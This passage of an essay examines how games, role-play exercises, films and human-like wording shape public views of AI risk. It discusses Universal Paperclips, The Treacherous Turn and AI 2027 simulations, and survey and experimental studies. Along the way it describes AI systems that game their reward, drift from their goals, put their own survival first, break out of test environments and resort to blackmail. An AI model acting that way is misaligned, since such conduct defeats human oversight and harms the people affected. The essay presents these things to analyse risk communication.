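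People appear on the screen mostly as a percentage called "Public Demand". Schmalzer explains that the display shows only what matters to the machine and leaves out anything that doesn't affect paperclips. A reviewer for Vice wondered what a world with 30,000% demand for paperclips would look like, and whether it had paperclip houses and paperclip religions, but the game never shows the player that world.

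Eventually the player releases a fleet of "HypnoDrones" and reads that all of Earth's resources are now available for making clips. The market disappears from the screen, and so do the people, whose fate Lantz doesn't explain. A player can easily end humanity without noticing when it happened, which conveys indifference better than an explanation in words would.

In the next stage, the screen lists 5.9 octillion grams of available matter, close to the real mass of the Earth. (An octillion is a one followed by 27 zeros.) Harvester drones collect the matter, wire drones turn it into wire, and factories turn the wire into clips. The player buys the drones and factories with paperclips. One factory costs 22 quadrillion clips, so a machine that cares only about paperclips has to give up an enormous number of them to get more later.

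By following the rules, players thus act out most of instrumental convergence, using habits they already have. The Vice reviewer points out that people hoard, improve themselves and pursue efficiency in nearly every strategy game. Lantz only had to attach those habits to a goal that nobody would defend.

### Probes that stop wanting paperclips

When the Earth's resources run out, the player launches probes that copy themselves and spread through space. The probes work better if the player gives them more trust and independence, but then more of them undergo "value drift" and abandon the goal of making paperclips. These "Drifters" go to war with the player, who now has the same problem that the human supervisors had in the first stage.

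50 Years of Text Games reproduces the screen from one playthrough. The player had launched 2,385 probes, which had produced 77.6 octillion descendants. Of these, 8.8 octillion had been lost to hazards, 5.9 octillion to value drift and 1.16 octillion in combat:

*77.6 − 8.8 − 5.9 − 1.16 ≈ 61.7 octillion probes left*

*5.9 ÷ 77.6 ≈ 0.076*

So about 7.6% of all the descendants had changed their goal. Hazards destroyed more probes, but Drifters survive and fight back. The 7.6% describes one moment in one game and doesn't indicate how often real AI systems would drift. Still, the game's numbers convey a sense of scale that is hard to put into a sentence. Getting from 2,385 probes to 77.6 octillion takes about 85 doublings even if no probe is lost, so a fault that is rare in any single copy has a vast number of chances to occur.

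A player who sees the Drifters' numbers rise will want to stop them, because every Drifter means fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky made the same point with Gandhi's pill, but here the player reaches the conclusion before anyone states the argument. Value drift also illustrates a problem for the people who build AI, since the player is by this stage far more capable than humanity ever was and still can't make helpers that reliably want what it wants.

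Lantz treats drift only as a rate of loss, though, so the player doesn't learn what causes a probe's goals to change. Anyone trying to explain why a company might end up with a misaligned AI has to cover that cause.

A player who wins the war goes on to turn all the other matter in the universe into paperclips. The "Emperor of Drift" then offers the player exile in a new world, where the game begins again. If the player refuses, the only matter left is the machine itself, and the player dismantles the drones, the factories and finally the computer's memory to make the last few clips. The Vice reviewer did this with "fear and grief". The machine had protected itself because it needed to exist to make paperclips, and it dismantles itself when that is the only way to make more. Turry and Clippy never reach that point, so readers of their stories can still think that the machine simply wanted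 to live.

### Absorbed in an arbitrary goal

Lantz thinks his players refute the common objection that a really intelligent machine would see that paperclips are pointless. He told an interviewer that a player is intelligent and yet "completely and utterly entranced by this arbitrary goal". Reviewers were entranced too. The Verge advised readers not to start if they had anything important to do that day or the next, and the Vice reviewer's friend asked for a hand to hold as the last of the universe ran out. These reactions come from people who liked the game enough to write about it or message their friends, so we can't infer from them how many of the two million players got bored and left.

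Lantz's comparison holds only partly, even for someone who stays up all night playing. He says himself that the only reason to make the number go up is that it's fun. Players make paperclips for the fun and close the tab when it runs out. They are more like the people in Yudkowsky's example, whom aliens pay a million dollars for each paperclip, than like a machine that wants paperclips for their own sake. The game shows that ordinary intelligence will serve a silly end for a reward, but not that a mind could have that end as its final goal. A moral realist could even cite the players as evidence against that possibility, since nearly all of them eventually see that the goal is silly and do something else.

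In a remark to Wired quoted in 50 Years of Text Games, Yudkowsky praised the game for giving players a sense of "what it's like" to be a thing that is "very, very, very not human". This seems right about attention, since a player spends hours reading reports on wire and power output and stops noticing people as soon as they no longer affect production. But "what it's like" is the phrase Nagel used about the bat, and his objection applies here. The game conveys what it would be like for a *person* to behave as a paperclip maximizer does. The player feels a thrill when the numbers jump and perhaps some guilt at the end, and the machine may feel neither.

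Schmalzer borrows the term "machine zone" from Natasha Dow Schüll's study of slot-machine gamblers, who used it for a trance in which worries and even awareness of the body fade. The game *Universal Paperclips* encourages something similar because its numbers rise at an increasing rate. The paperclip count has nine digits at the end of the first stage and fifty-six at the end of the game, and it keeps climbing while the player is out of the room. Schmalzer argues that it becomes hard to say whether the person or the computer is playing, and that both are following the same rule, to make paperclips.

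He then takes some of this back, because the buttons, screen and readable numbers are there for a human being. A computer would need none of them to track its own state, so the display that gives the player access to the machine's world also separates the player from it. In his phrase, the player and the computer "withdraw from each other". A game without such a display would get closer to the machine, but nobody could play it. If he is right, better design can't fix this in games about AI.

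### A satire of business

Many players thought *Universal Paperclips* was about capitalism. One critic called the parallel hard to escape and described financial markets as an intelligence that nobody can control and that is already remaking the planet for profit. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* reads the paperclip story as horror about accumulation and faults Bostrom for criticising the race to build AI but not the economic system that produced it.

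The first stage supports reading the game as a satire of capitalism. The player advertises, speculates on the stock market, buys out competitors and ends up with a monopoly. But the Rhizome essay also mentions that early in the game, players have to retrain themselves to maximise paperclips rather than wealth. Money is only a means, and it disappears from the screen as soon as it has no further use. If the game were mainly a satire of capitalism, one would expect profit to remain the goal.

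The two readings are compatible, and a communicator could use both. Many people who find a murderous computer absurd will accept that a company can poison a river without hating anyone downstream. But someone who takes the game as a joke about business may come away more suspicious of Amazon without becoming more suspicious of AI, like the listener who blamed companies after hearing Stuart Russell talk about King Midas.

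Designers of clicker games, the genre of Frank Lantz's *Universal Paperclips*, know they have little control over how players take their games. Ian Bogost, another academic who makes games, built *Cow Clicker* in 2010 to mock the compulsive games on Facebook. Players got a cow and could click on it once every six hours. More than 50,000 people played it in the first few months, many of them sincerely. Even Lantz began thinking of ways to make it more fun, and Bogost had to tell him that the lack of fun was the point.

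The Rhizome essay also questions the scenario itself, doubting that an AI with such intricate abilities would misunderstand what its creators meant and predicting that it would see humanity as a resource worth keeping. The doubt doesn't affect the argument, in which the AI understands what they meant and doesn't care. Lantz's game illustrates a problem with the prediction. People are a resource throughout the first stage, as customers and sources of trust, but the player drops them when something more productive comes along. We could rely on our usefulness to an AI only if we believed it would never find a better alternative.

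### What the player never has to face

Lantz left out the parts of the argument that people dispute most, and he says nothing about training. The goal is on the screen from the start, and the player never sees anyone aim at one goal and get another. Schmalzer and the Vice reviewer both thought hard about the game, yet they explain the danger as a failure to define the machine's rules or to program in the value of human life. Yudkowsky says this lesson about wording was never the point. They had other sources for it, but nothing in the game would have corrected them.

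The player also faces little of the uncertainty that a real misaligned AI would face. A bad choice of upgrades can leave the player waiting for days, but they never have to wonder whether the situation is a test, whether the humans suspect anything or whether the drones will work.

The humans also don't resist. A player who runs out of wire and money can beg the supervisors for cash. Nobody investigates the HypnoDrones or switches the machine off, and the only serious enemies are the player's own probes. This makes practical sense, because a game in which somebody switched the machine off at 2,000 clips would end in a few minutes. But a player who doubted that an AI could overpower humanity has no reason to doubt it less after beating people who never resisted.

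### Playing the AI against other people

In a role-playing game, somebody can play the humans and try to win. In *The Treacherous Turn*, for example, the players jointly control one misaligned AI in the modern world, while a game master decides how everyone else responds. The game's title is Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI that has been behaving well becomes strong enough to stop pretending.

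According to The Treacherous Turn's *Downloads* page, the beginners' scenario starts with the AI in confinement. The AI was built to play games and is now in an unfamiliar one, where its score depends on expressions of human happiness. The players know that people want to be happy and not just look happy, but they pursue the score anyway because that is how to win. This makes the scenario a better lesson than most paperclip stories, since it puts the players in the position of a machine that understands what people want and pursues something else.

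It also has an obvious weakness. The scenario is lighthearted and rewards outlandish plans, so players will probably enjoy scheming and could easily come away picturing an AI that enjoys it too. They also decide what to do next by arguing aloud as a group, which is a very human way to represent an alien mind.

Nobody seems to have measured what players learn from *The Treacherous Turn*. *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas*, an early proposal for such a game, suggested that it could noticeably raise awareness of AI risk. *AI takeover tabletop RPG*, a later call for playtesters, mentioned possibly paying for recordings of their sessions, which could have been useful evidence. The announcement, *The Treacherous Turn is finished*, recommends the game as an enjoyable way to think through what a misaligned AI might try, but doesn't report that it changed anyone's beliefs. A reader passed on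 one person's "mild skeptical distaste" that the game was advertised as useful first and fun second. The reply was that the team had designed it almost entirely for fun, since nobody would learn anything from a game they didn't want to play.

*Intelligence Rising* has a longer record, but its players act as governments and technology companies, not as the AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version in which one player might be the chief executive of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, and another the head of its AI laboratory. Each turn, the players negotiate and then choose some public actions and some secret ones, while working through a tree of possible technologies. Players reported high satisfaction and wanted to play again, but people can enjoy a game without changing their beliefs.

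Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising* and almost 200 hours of play. They relied on the facilitators' memories and notes, with completed forms for 17 sessions. An evaluation by participants was still "forthcoming". Facilitators can see that players raced each other or failed to strike a deal, but not whether a player went home thinking that extinction was more likely. The same limit applies to *The Endgame*, a newer live role-play in which about 40 people act as AI companies, investors and governments (*Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*).

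The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, runs an exercise that includes the AI as a character. It takes four hours and 8 to 14 people, and the team has run it more than 30 times, according to the project's *About Us* page. It begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman AI programmer and China has stolen a copy. From there the players decide what happens. Most runs end with superintelligence. In some runs the AI follows human intentions, in others it is misaligned, and a few have escalated to a world war.

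Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI in one run of a crisis simulation. About a dozen people were at the table, including one playing a US president and a man representing the whole AI safety community. Adler writes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that he first rolled dice to determine what his character valued. The resulting AI wasn't evil, but it was supposed to put its own survival ahead of what was right for people whenever the two conflicted.

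The dice cleverly solve a problem with the written scenario, where Agent-4 is misaligned in both endings. In the game, the AI may turn out to want what its makers wanted, but the other players don't know whether it does. They have to judge from its behaviour how far to trust it, as people would with a real AI. But the dice also settle by chance how likely training is to go wrong, which is what sceptics most want to know. The number of the 30 runs that ended in disaster would therefore reflect the dice and the players' choices, and couldn't be used to estimate that likelihood.

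Adler acknowledged another limit: he is not a superintelligence, and he assumed that all his plans were worse than a real one's would be. Vernor Vinge's problem with writing superhuman characters also applies to playing them.

All this evidence about persuasion is testimony. The AI Futures Project says that many participants found the exercise helpful. They included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists, most of whom had presumably thought about AI a good deal beforehand. Adler says in his title that the exercise changed his thinking, but he already believed that nobody knows how to make AI behave as intended. Nobody compared the players with similar people who had spent the four hours on something else, and very few players were members of the general public.

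### Stories about one's own life

Researchers at the University of Michigan have run the kind of experiment that the game designers haven't, though about other risks. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would feel psychologically closer to a distant risk, meaning that it felt nearer and more relevant to their own lives, after writing a story in which it happened to them.

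A participant first answers questions about their life. One language model uses the answers to write an opening, a second predicts how the event would affect that participant, and a third arranges the consequences into a plot. The participant then continues the story. Whenever they pause, a fourth model suggests a few words, which they can accept with a keystroke or ignore. The writing takes six or seven minutes.

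The team ran two experiments, each of which randomly assigned people to one of three groups. One group used the As-If Machine to write about a risk, another read an expert's story on the same subject, and the third used the same software to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. In the first experiment, which had 1,007 American participants, the first group wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. In the second, which had 894 participants, that group wrote about a day when a cyberattack disabled satellites.

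The differences below are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread. If answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.36 moves an average person from the middle of the comparison group to above about 64% of it, and a rise of 0.54 moves them above about 71%.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological closeness | Reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
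| Psychological closeness | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Closeness rose by almost the same amount in both experiments, but support for doing something about the risk rose a lot for satellites and barely at all for science funding. In the science funding experiment, reading the expert's story raised closeness by about 0.44 compared with unrelated writing (0.80 − 0.36), but support was no higher (0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06). People can feel that an issue is much closer to their own lives without changing their minds about what to do.

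Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that opinions about science funding were already fixed. The news media had covered it about 30 times as much as satellite security in the previous two years, and people's politics better predicted their views on it. Among participants who said they knew little about science funding, the As-If Machine raised support by 0.32 compared with the expert's story. It had almost no effect on the rest. This fits the explanation well, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. For example, in the second the team replaced two attitude questions with seven that were more sensitive.

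For science funding, the As-If Machine and the expert's story differed in mood as well as in whose life was at stake, which makes them harder to compare. The story was a hopeful one about a girl whom a new treatment had cured of cancer, while the As-If Machine had people imagine a frightening delay in their own care. The team also tested the software as a package, so they can't say whether the personal details, the opening or the act of writing produced the effects. They asked their questions straight afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted a week.

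### Closeness and absorption

Writers who put their faith in fiction usually have a different process in mind. They hope for narrative transportation, a reader's absorption in a story, which psychologists think lowers resistance to its message. The Michigan team measured this as well. Combining both experiments, they found that the As-If Machine raised closeness by 0.37 compared with the experts' stories, and that each further unit of closeness went with 0.42 more support for the policy. Transportation entered the picture only as a result of closeness:

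*through closeness alone: 0.37 × 0.42 ≈ 0.15*

*through closeness and then transportation: 0.37 × 0.61 × 0.21 ≈ 0.05*

Transportation, or absorption in the story, added nothing on its own, because the As-If Machine absorbed people no more than the experts' stories did once the analysis accounted for how close people felt to the issue. However, the team didn't assign closeness at random, and people answered the questions about closeness, transportation and policy in one sitting. Someone who already cared about satellites might have reported feeling close to the issue for that reason. If the finding holds, it is discouraging for a novelist like Max Harms, whose readers may be wholly absorbed in a robot's life without feeling that any of it concerns them.

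Participants' comments on the satellite story help explain why it worked. About a third of those who said what had been effective mentioned discovering how much they depended on satellites, often because their cards and phones would no longer pay for anything. The most common complaint was that the story was implausible, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable." Support still rose more on this topic than on the other, so communicators needn't assume that a scenario has failed because part of the audience finds it implausible.

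Other participants became so caught up in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. Some who wrote about satellites felt close to the risk but didn't understand it. They said their story never explained how the attack had caused the disruption or how anyone could have prevented it.

### How much of this applies to AI

Neither experiment was about AI risk, and everyone in them wrote as a human being. The effect on closeness was very similar for two unrelated subjects, so it would probably appear for AI too, at least for disasters that people survive. A person can imagine an ordinary evening on which nothing accepts their card, but extinction is a harder case because no one would be alive afterwards. The story would have to be about the weeks before, and it might well leave a participant more worried about a power cut or losing their job than about the end of humanity.

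It is harder to guess whether support for a policy would follow. AI was constantly in the news by the autumn of 2026, which makes it seem like science funding. But the argument about what a superintelligence would want may still be new to most people who have heard the headlines, which makes it seem more like satellite security.

People put in the machine's place may give it human feelings. In the Michigan experiments, the software supplied physical detail but left the inner life to the participants, because the team had instructed it not to attribute thoughts or emotions to them. Participants filled the gap with words like "feel", "wonder", "worried" and "panic", and with many first-person pronouns. If asked to write as a paperclip maximizer, they would very likely do the same and portray it as worried.

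The tool may still appeal to campaigners because it makes risks feel closer in seven minutes, and it worked equally well on people with a low opinion of AI. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that it could also make an invented danger feel closer, so this effect doesn't show that the audience has been told the truth.

### A missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to play or read as an AI and then measured how much AI worried them. The nearest is about kindness to robots. In *Influence of perspective taking through robotic virtual agents on prosocial behavior* (Hang, Ono and Yamada, 2022), people watched one robot help another from the viewpoint of either the helper or the robot that needed help. They then played a dictator game, in which one player decides how much to share and the other has no say. Those who had taken the viewpoint of the robot in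 need behaved more generously towards a robot, but their behaviour towards another person didn't change.

Hang and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that playing the AI makes people warier of it. Taking a machine's perspective might make them fonder of it, and players of *Universal Paperclips* already cheer on their probes against the Drifters. But the study wasn't about risk, and a robot that needs help is very different from a machine that dismantles the Earth.

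The experiment would be fairly easy to run. Schmalzer separates a game's rules from its fiction, and a researcher could keep the rules of Lantz's game but change the fiction, so that some players run an AI and others run a company with human managers. A third group could play *Cookie Clicker*, which has much the same rising numbers but isn't based on an argument. Afterwards, everyone would explain in their own words why the machine in Bostrom's example kills people, estimate how likely that is, say how much it worries them and rank AI against other problems. Asking them what the machine felt about the people it killed would also show whether an hour of playing as the machine had made it seem any less human.

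## What films and human-like wording do to audiences

Almost everyone knows of a film in which machines turn on humanity. The plot is older than the electronic computer. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rebel and wipe out the human race. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war. Members of the public already have such stories in mind when someone explains superintelligence to them.

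### Robot wars and robot vacuum cleaners

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reports interviews with 60 undergraduates in Budapest. None was taking a science or engineering degree, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. Half were interviewed in 2021–22, before ChatGPT came out, and half in 2024–25. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely. They asked separately what the student expected to happen, so a student could describe a robot war in detail without thinking one would happen.

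More than half the students said the bad future was easier to talk about than the good one. Students' bad futures included civil war between humans and robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing useful left to do. About a third of the students used film titles as shorthand, including one who answered "Like the Matrix!" The good futures were vague or modest, such as better healthcare, robots that wash the dishes, and a whole house that works like a robot vacuum cleaner.

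Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction before anyone asked about it. Only eight said it hadn't influenced them, and seven of those eight had also brought it up unprompted. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

But the students seldom treated films as predictions. Two thought science fiction highly realistic and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Typically, they thought it contained some truth, "terribly amplified". Students tended to put the worst scenarios 100 to 200 years away. A few disliked the films' gloom so much that they had become more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film plot. This is a plausible worry for anyone trying to explain the risk of extinction, but the interviews didn't test it.

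The bad futures the students imagined are also mostly about machines that rebel or rule, which are things people do to one another. Some of the films are closer to Bostrom's argument, because their machines have a reason to attack that doesn't require hatred. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills most of the crew once they plan to disconnect it, and in the second *Terminator* film Skynet attacks after its operators try to switch it off. The students remembered the flames and the running from the films, but a communicator could start from the machines' reasons for attacking.

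A sample of sixty students from one city can't show how common any of this is, and asking people to imagine a terrible future invites them to think of films. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, used a more neutral question. In March 2020, they asked 1,936 Americans for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Nearly half made general comments such as "robots" or "computers". Eleven per cent mentioned science fiction, and fewer than 2% named *The Terminator* or Skynet. About 3% said that AI would take over or end the world. People may well think of films when asked to picture a catastrophe, but most don't seem to think of AI that way by default.

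### Why fans are poor evidence

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, found that people who had seen more robot films were less negative about robots. This is the opposite of what one would expect if frightening films made people fear machines. The researchers gave 287 people a list of twelve robot films, some with friendly robots and some with menacing ones, and asked which they had seen. The correlation was −0.28, so the number of films seen accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes (0.28 × 0.28 ≈ 0.08).

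The survey doesn't show that *The Terminator* makes people like robots, because people who already liked technology would watch more robot films and like robots more even if the films had no effect. Riek and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Their sample makes it more of a problem, since they recruited 132 of the 287 participants at a London event where people had dressed up to watch an unannounced film, which turned out to be *Blade Runner*.

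Questioning the same people again later is a better method because it shows whose opinions change. Brewer and colleagues did this with 1,205 of their participants after about six months. Overall, how much science fiction people watched didn't predict whether they had become more or less supportive of AI. Among people who regularly followed technology news, however, a statistical model predicted later support of 2.89 for keen science fiction viewers and 2.30 for those who watched none, on a scale from 0 to 4. Among keen viewers, it predicted 1.77 for those who often talked about technology with friends and family and 2.65 for those who never did. Adding all such combinations to the model explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in attitudes. The claim that science fiction viewers favour AI more therefore holds for some viewers and some questions, and even then it doesn't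 show that the films caused the difference.

The student who had never seen *Terminator* is also an example of why comparing viewers with non-viewers may miss the films' effect. If film images reach everybody through jokes and headlines, the two groups would differ little even if the films had changed everyone's mind.

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by assigning people to groups at random. On the site Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe one they ran on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They asked people which hit science fiction films and shows they had seen, including several with killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets. Half the sample got the film questions first, so they had the films in mind when asked about the weapons.

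The reminder made no significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most devoted viewers. They were a small part of the sample of 1,000, so this result is less certain than the overall one. Young and Carpenter randomly assigned the reminder but not how much science fiction people had watched, so they can't tell whether the films changed these viewers or whether they were different to begin with. A person can also oppose autonomous weapons without believing that an AI would ever pursue a goal of its own. When participants explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or military reasons.

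Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, used the same survey of 1,936 Americans to test pictures from films directly. They were studying framing, which means choosing which aspects of an issue to stress. Some participants read that AI could "spell the end of humanity", some that it could improve lives, some both and some neither. Participants also saw either no picture or one of three sets: the Alexa and Siri assistants, two real household robots, or a Terminator with the Skynet logo, plus Ultron, the villain of an Avengers film.

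The pictures made a difference only in combination with the texts. Support for AI ranged from 2.22 out of 4, among people who read about the end of humanity and saw the film villains, to 2.70, among those who read the hopeful sentence and saw Alexa and Siri. Those are the extremes of sixteen groups of about 120 people each, so chance has probably exaggerated the gap. The sentence about the end of humanity didn't significantly lower support compared with no sentence.

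A two-hour film gives people much more exposure than one still picture, so it might affect them more. Bingaman and colleagues also measured only whether people wanted to develop, fund or ban AI, so they could have missed people who came to think extinction was more likely but still wanted the research to continue.

### What a nuclear film changed

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear war and its survivors. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts the audience at over 80 million, and *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (Physicians for Social Responsibility, 2018) puts it at more than 100 million. Because researchers knew in advance when a large part of the country would be watching, they had a better opportunity to study the film's effects than most films offer.

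Crossen and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film aired. They also looked at what people sent to the White House, Congress, the network and antinuclear groups. The film didn't transform opinion about nuclear arms or start a new movement against them. The one surprise was that it helped President Reagan, since many people had expected it to discredit his arms build-up.

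Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, came to a different conclusion. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They found substantial changes in the salience of nuclear war and in how likely people thought it was. People also rated their chances of surviving a war lower, had less wish to survive one and felt less able to prevent one. Even so, more people intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially among those who had watched. Many of the other changes also appeared among people who hadn't seen the film, and Schofield and Pavelchak think the widely publicised argument about it was partly responsible.

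Both results could be right. A war can come to seem nearer without changing people's opinions about weapons policy, and Schofield and Pavelchak say the well-known polls had concentrated on policy. Timing may matter too, because a survey that began on the evening of the broadcast would have missed any effect of the two weeks of controversy before it. But Schofield and Pavelchak had no comparison group that had escaped the publicity, and other news could explain some of the change, such as American nuclear missiles beginning to arrive in West Germany that same week.

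Reagan watched the film and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective and left me greatly depressed". He later became more conciliatory towards Moscow, and popular accounts often link this change to the film. A scholar interviewed by The Open University is more cautious and sees the film largely as a reflection of the mood at the time.

*Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, a post on the forum reader GreaterWrong, argues that a realistic film about AI that ends in humanity's destruction may be the only way to change public opinion. According to Netflix Junkie's *'The AI Doc' 2026 Draws Inspiration from 'The Day After'* (2026), a recent documentary took that nuclear drama as a model.

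The blockbuster post also identifies the main weakness of the comparison, which is that people in 1983 had good reason to think that they and their children could die in a nuclear war, because several countries had the weapons and there had been close calls. *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)* similarly argues that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had left nobody in doubt about what the bomb could do.

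Knowing about Hiroshima also helped viewers judge which films to take seriously. Drollette (2026), in *Introduction*, recalls that a remarkable number of horror films used radiation as a plot device, while others focused on the scale of the devastation. In *Them!* (1954), atomic tests produce giant ants, but viewers who knew about Hiroshima would not have put *The Day After* in the same category. Viewers of a sober film about superintelligence would have no such event to help them distinguish it from *The Terminator*.

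An AI film would also have to show why the machine would kill people, or the destruction wouldn't make sense. ABC's writers didn't have to explain a warhead's motives, because it has none. Much of the AI film's audience will already have an explanation from Hollywood.

Real incidents may not help as much as campaigners hope. In July 2026 an OpenAI system broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the date, 22 July, had become known as "Skynet Day". The nickname links a computer break-in to the nuclear war in the Terminator films, which shows how readily people can interpret a real event through a film.

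Everyday experience with AI may even turn people's attention to harms other than the worst case. The Budapest students who had used ChatGPT relied less on films than the earlier group did and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions, though some thought that fluent chatbots made the films look less far-fetched. Experience had made the worst case easier to picture for nuclear weapons, but for these students it mostly made AI's smaller harms easier to picture.

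### From "killer robots" to "hallucinations"

Words, like pictures, can suggest a mind. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of scaring the public. Before her work with Young, Carpenter tested this accusation in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which she reported on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half read questions about "killer robots" and "lethal robots", and the other half read the same questions in drier military language. Most people in both groups opposed the weapons, and the difference between the groups was within the survey's margin of error. One reader of the blog worried instead that a comic-book name would make a serious issue easy to laugh at. Carpenter replied that the name didn't seem to have much effect in either direction.

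Critics complain more broadly that everyday descriptions of AI in human-like language lead the public to overestimate what AI systems can do, to trust them too much or to fear them for the wrong reasons. For example, saying that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it states something false suggests that it perceives things. The critics fear that such misunderstandings affect decisions such as whether the police should use facial recognition.

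Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, point out that this complaint depends on an assumption few people had tested. They cite two earlier experiments that found no overall effect of human-like or trust-related wording on how people judged AI products. Their own experiment covered a broader set of opinions about AI.

They took three published articles about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and three about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as Netflix. They edited each set into a human-like version and a plain version with the same content. The human-like version states that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version refers to "the mechanisms behind them". For the plain version, they replaced verbs associated with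 people, such as "thinks", with others such as "processes", and rewrote sentences so that people used the AI instead of the AI acting by itself.

The participants were Americans with no background in computer science, recruited online between January and May 2026. Each answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 of 900 people. Of these, 718 read one of the four edited sets. The other 97, whom the researchers called the "Doomsday" group, read frightening articles about AI.

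The questions covered thirteen outcomes, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether AI will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works and whether humans might lose control. For each outcome the team compared how much opinions changed after reading each version:

*effect of wording = change after the human-like version − change after the plain version*

For example, agreement with statements about losing control fell by 0.29 points on a five-point scale after the human-like text about language models and by 0.41 after the plain one, so the drop was 0.12 smaller after the human-like text. For recommendation systems, agreement fell by 0.75 after the human-like text and 0.69 after the plain one, so the drop was 0.06 larger. Averaging the two differences gives a drop 0.03 smaller after the human-like text, which is practically nothing.

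Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, because an ordinary significance test can't distinguish evidence that wording has no effect from a lack of evidence. For loss of control, the results were about seven times as probable if wording had no effect as if it had an effect of the sort the team thought plausible. The team counted a factor above 3 as moderate evidence, above 10 as strong, and between one third and 3 as inconclusive.

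No outcome gave even moderate evidence that the wording mattered, whether language models and recommendation systems were analysed together or separately. With the two combined, twelve of the thirteen outcomes gave moderate evidence for no effect, and the other, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. For language models alone, seven outcomes favoured no effect and six were inconclusive. For recommendation systems alone, ten favoured no effect and three were inconclusive.

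A large immediate effect looks unlikely, but a small one could still exist. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one, and the team expected effects of around half a point on a five-point scale. When they halved that expectation, only two of the thirteen outcomes for language models still counted as evidence for no effect, and the other eleven were inconclusive.

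A single session, averaging 38 minutes, also can't show what years of human-like language do. Three quarters of the participants used AI at least occasionally, and they had presumably read many times that chatbots "think" and "know". Eight more pages may not have added much to the effect of that earlier exposure. One more picture of a Terminator may add little for the same reason.

### Ninety-seven frightened readers

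Hou and colleagues included the Doomsday group to check that a short reading session could change opinions at all. Its members read excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the danger, and an Anthropic report on AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulated companies. The researchers compared the members' answers before and after reading, but didn't compare them with another group's.

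The table gives the average change in each group on a five-point scale.

| Outcome | Language models, human-like | Language models, plain | Recommendation systems, human-like | Recommendation systems, plain | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive view of AI's effect on society | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| Confidence in safety testing | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
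| Agreement that humans may lose control | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.14 |

The Doomsday readers became more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor above 147,000) and less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). Both opinions became slightly more positive in the other four groups, so answering twice is unlikely to explain the Doomsday readers' shift. There was moderate evidence that their views on replacing workers, and on how much blame users and developers deserve, had hardly changed.

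The result on loss of control, the outcome closest to the argument about superintelligence, was inconclusive, partly because people saw different statements before and after reading. The first were mild, such as that AI systems can influence people's opinions. The later ones were stronger, including that "humans may no longer be able to turn them off". Agreement fell in every group, probably because the second set was harder to accept. It fell least among the Doomsday readers, which is consistent with the articles having made them more worried about losing control. But the team didn't test that comparison, and a before-and-after figure based on different statements can't show whether the articles had that effect.

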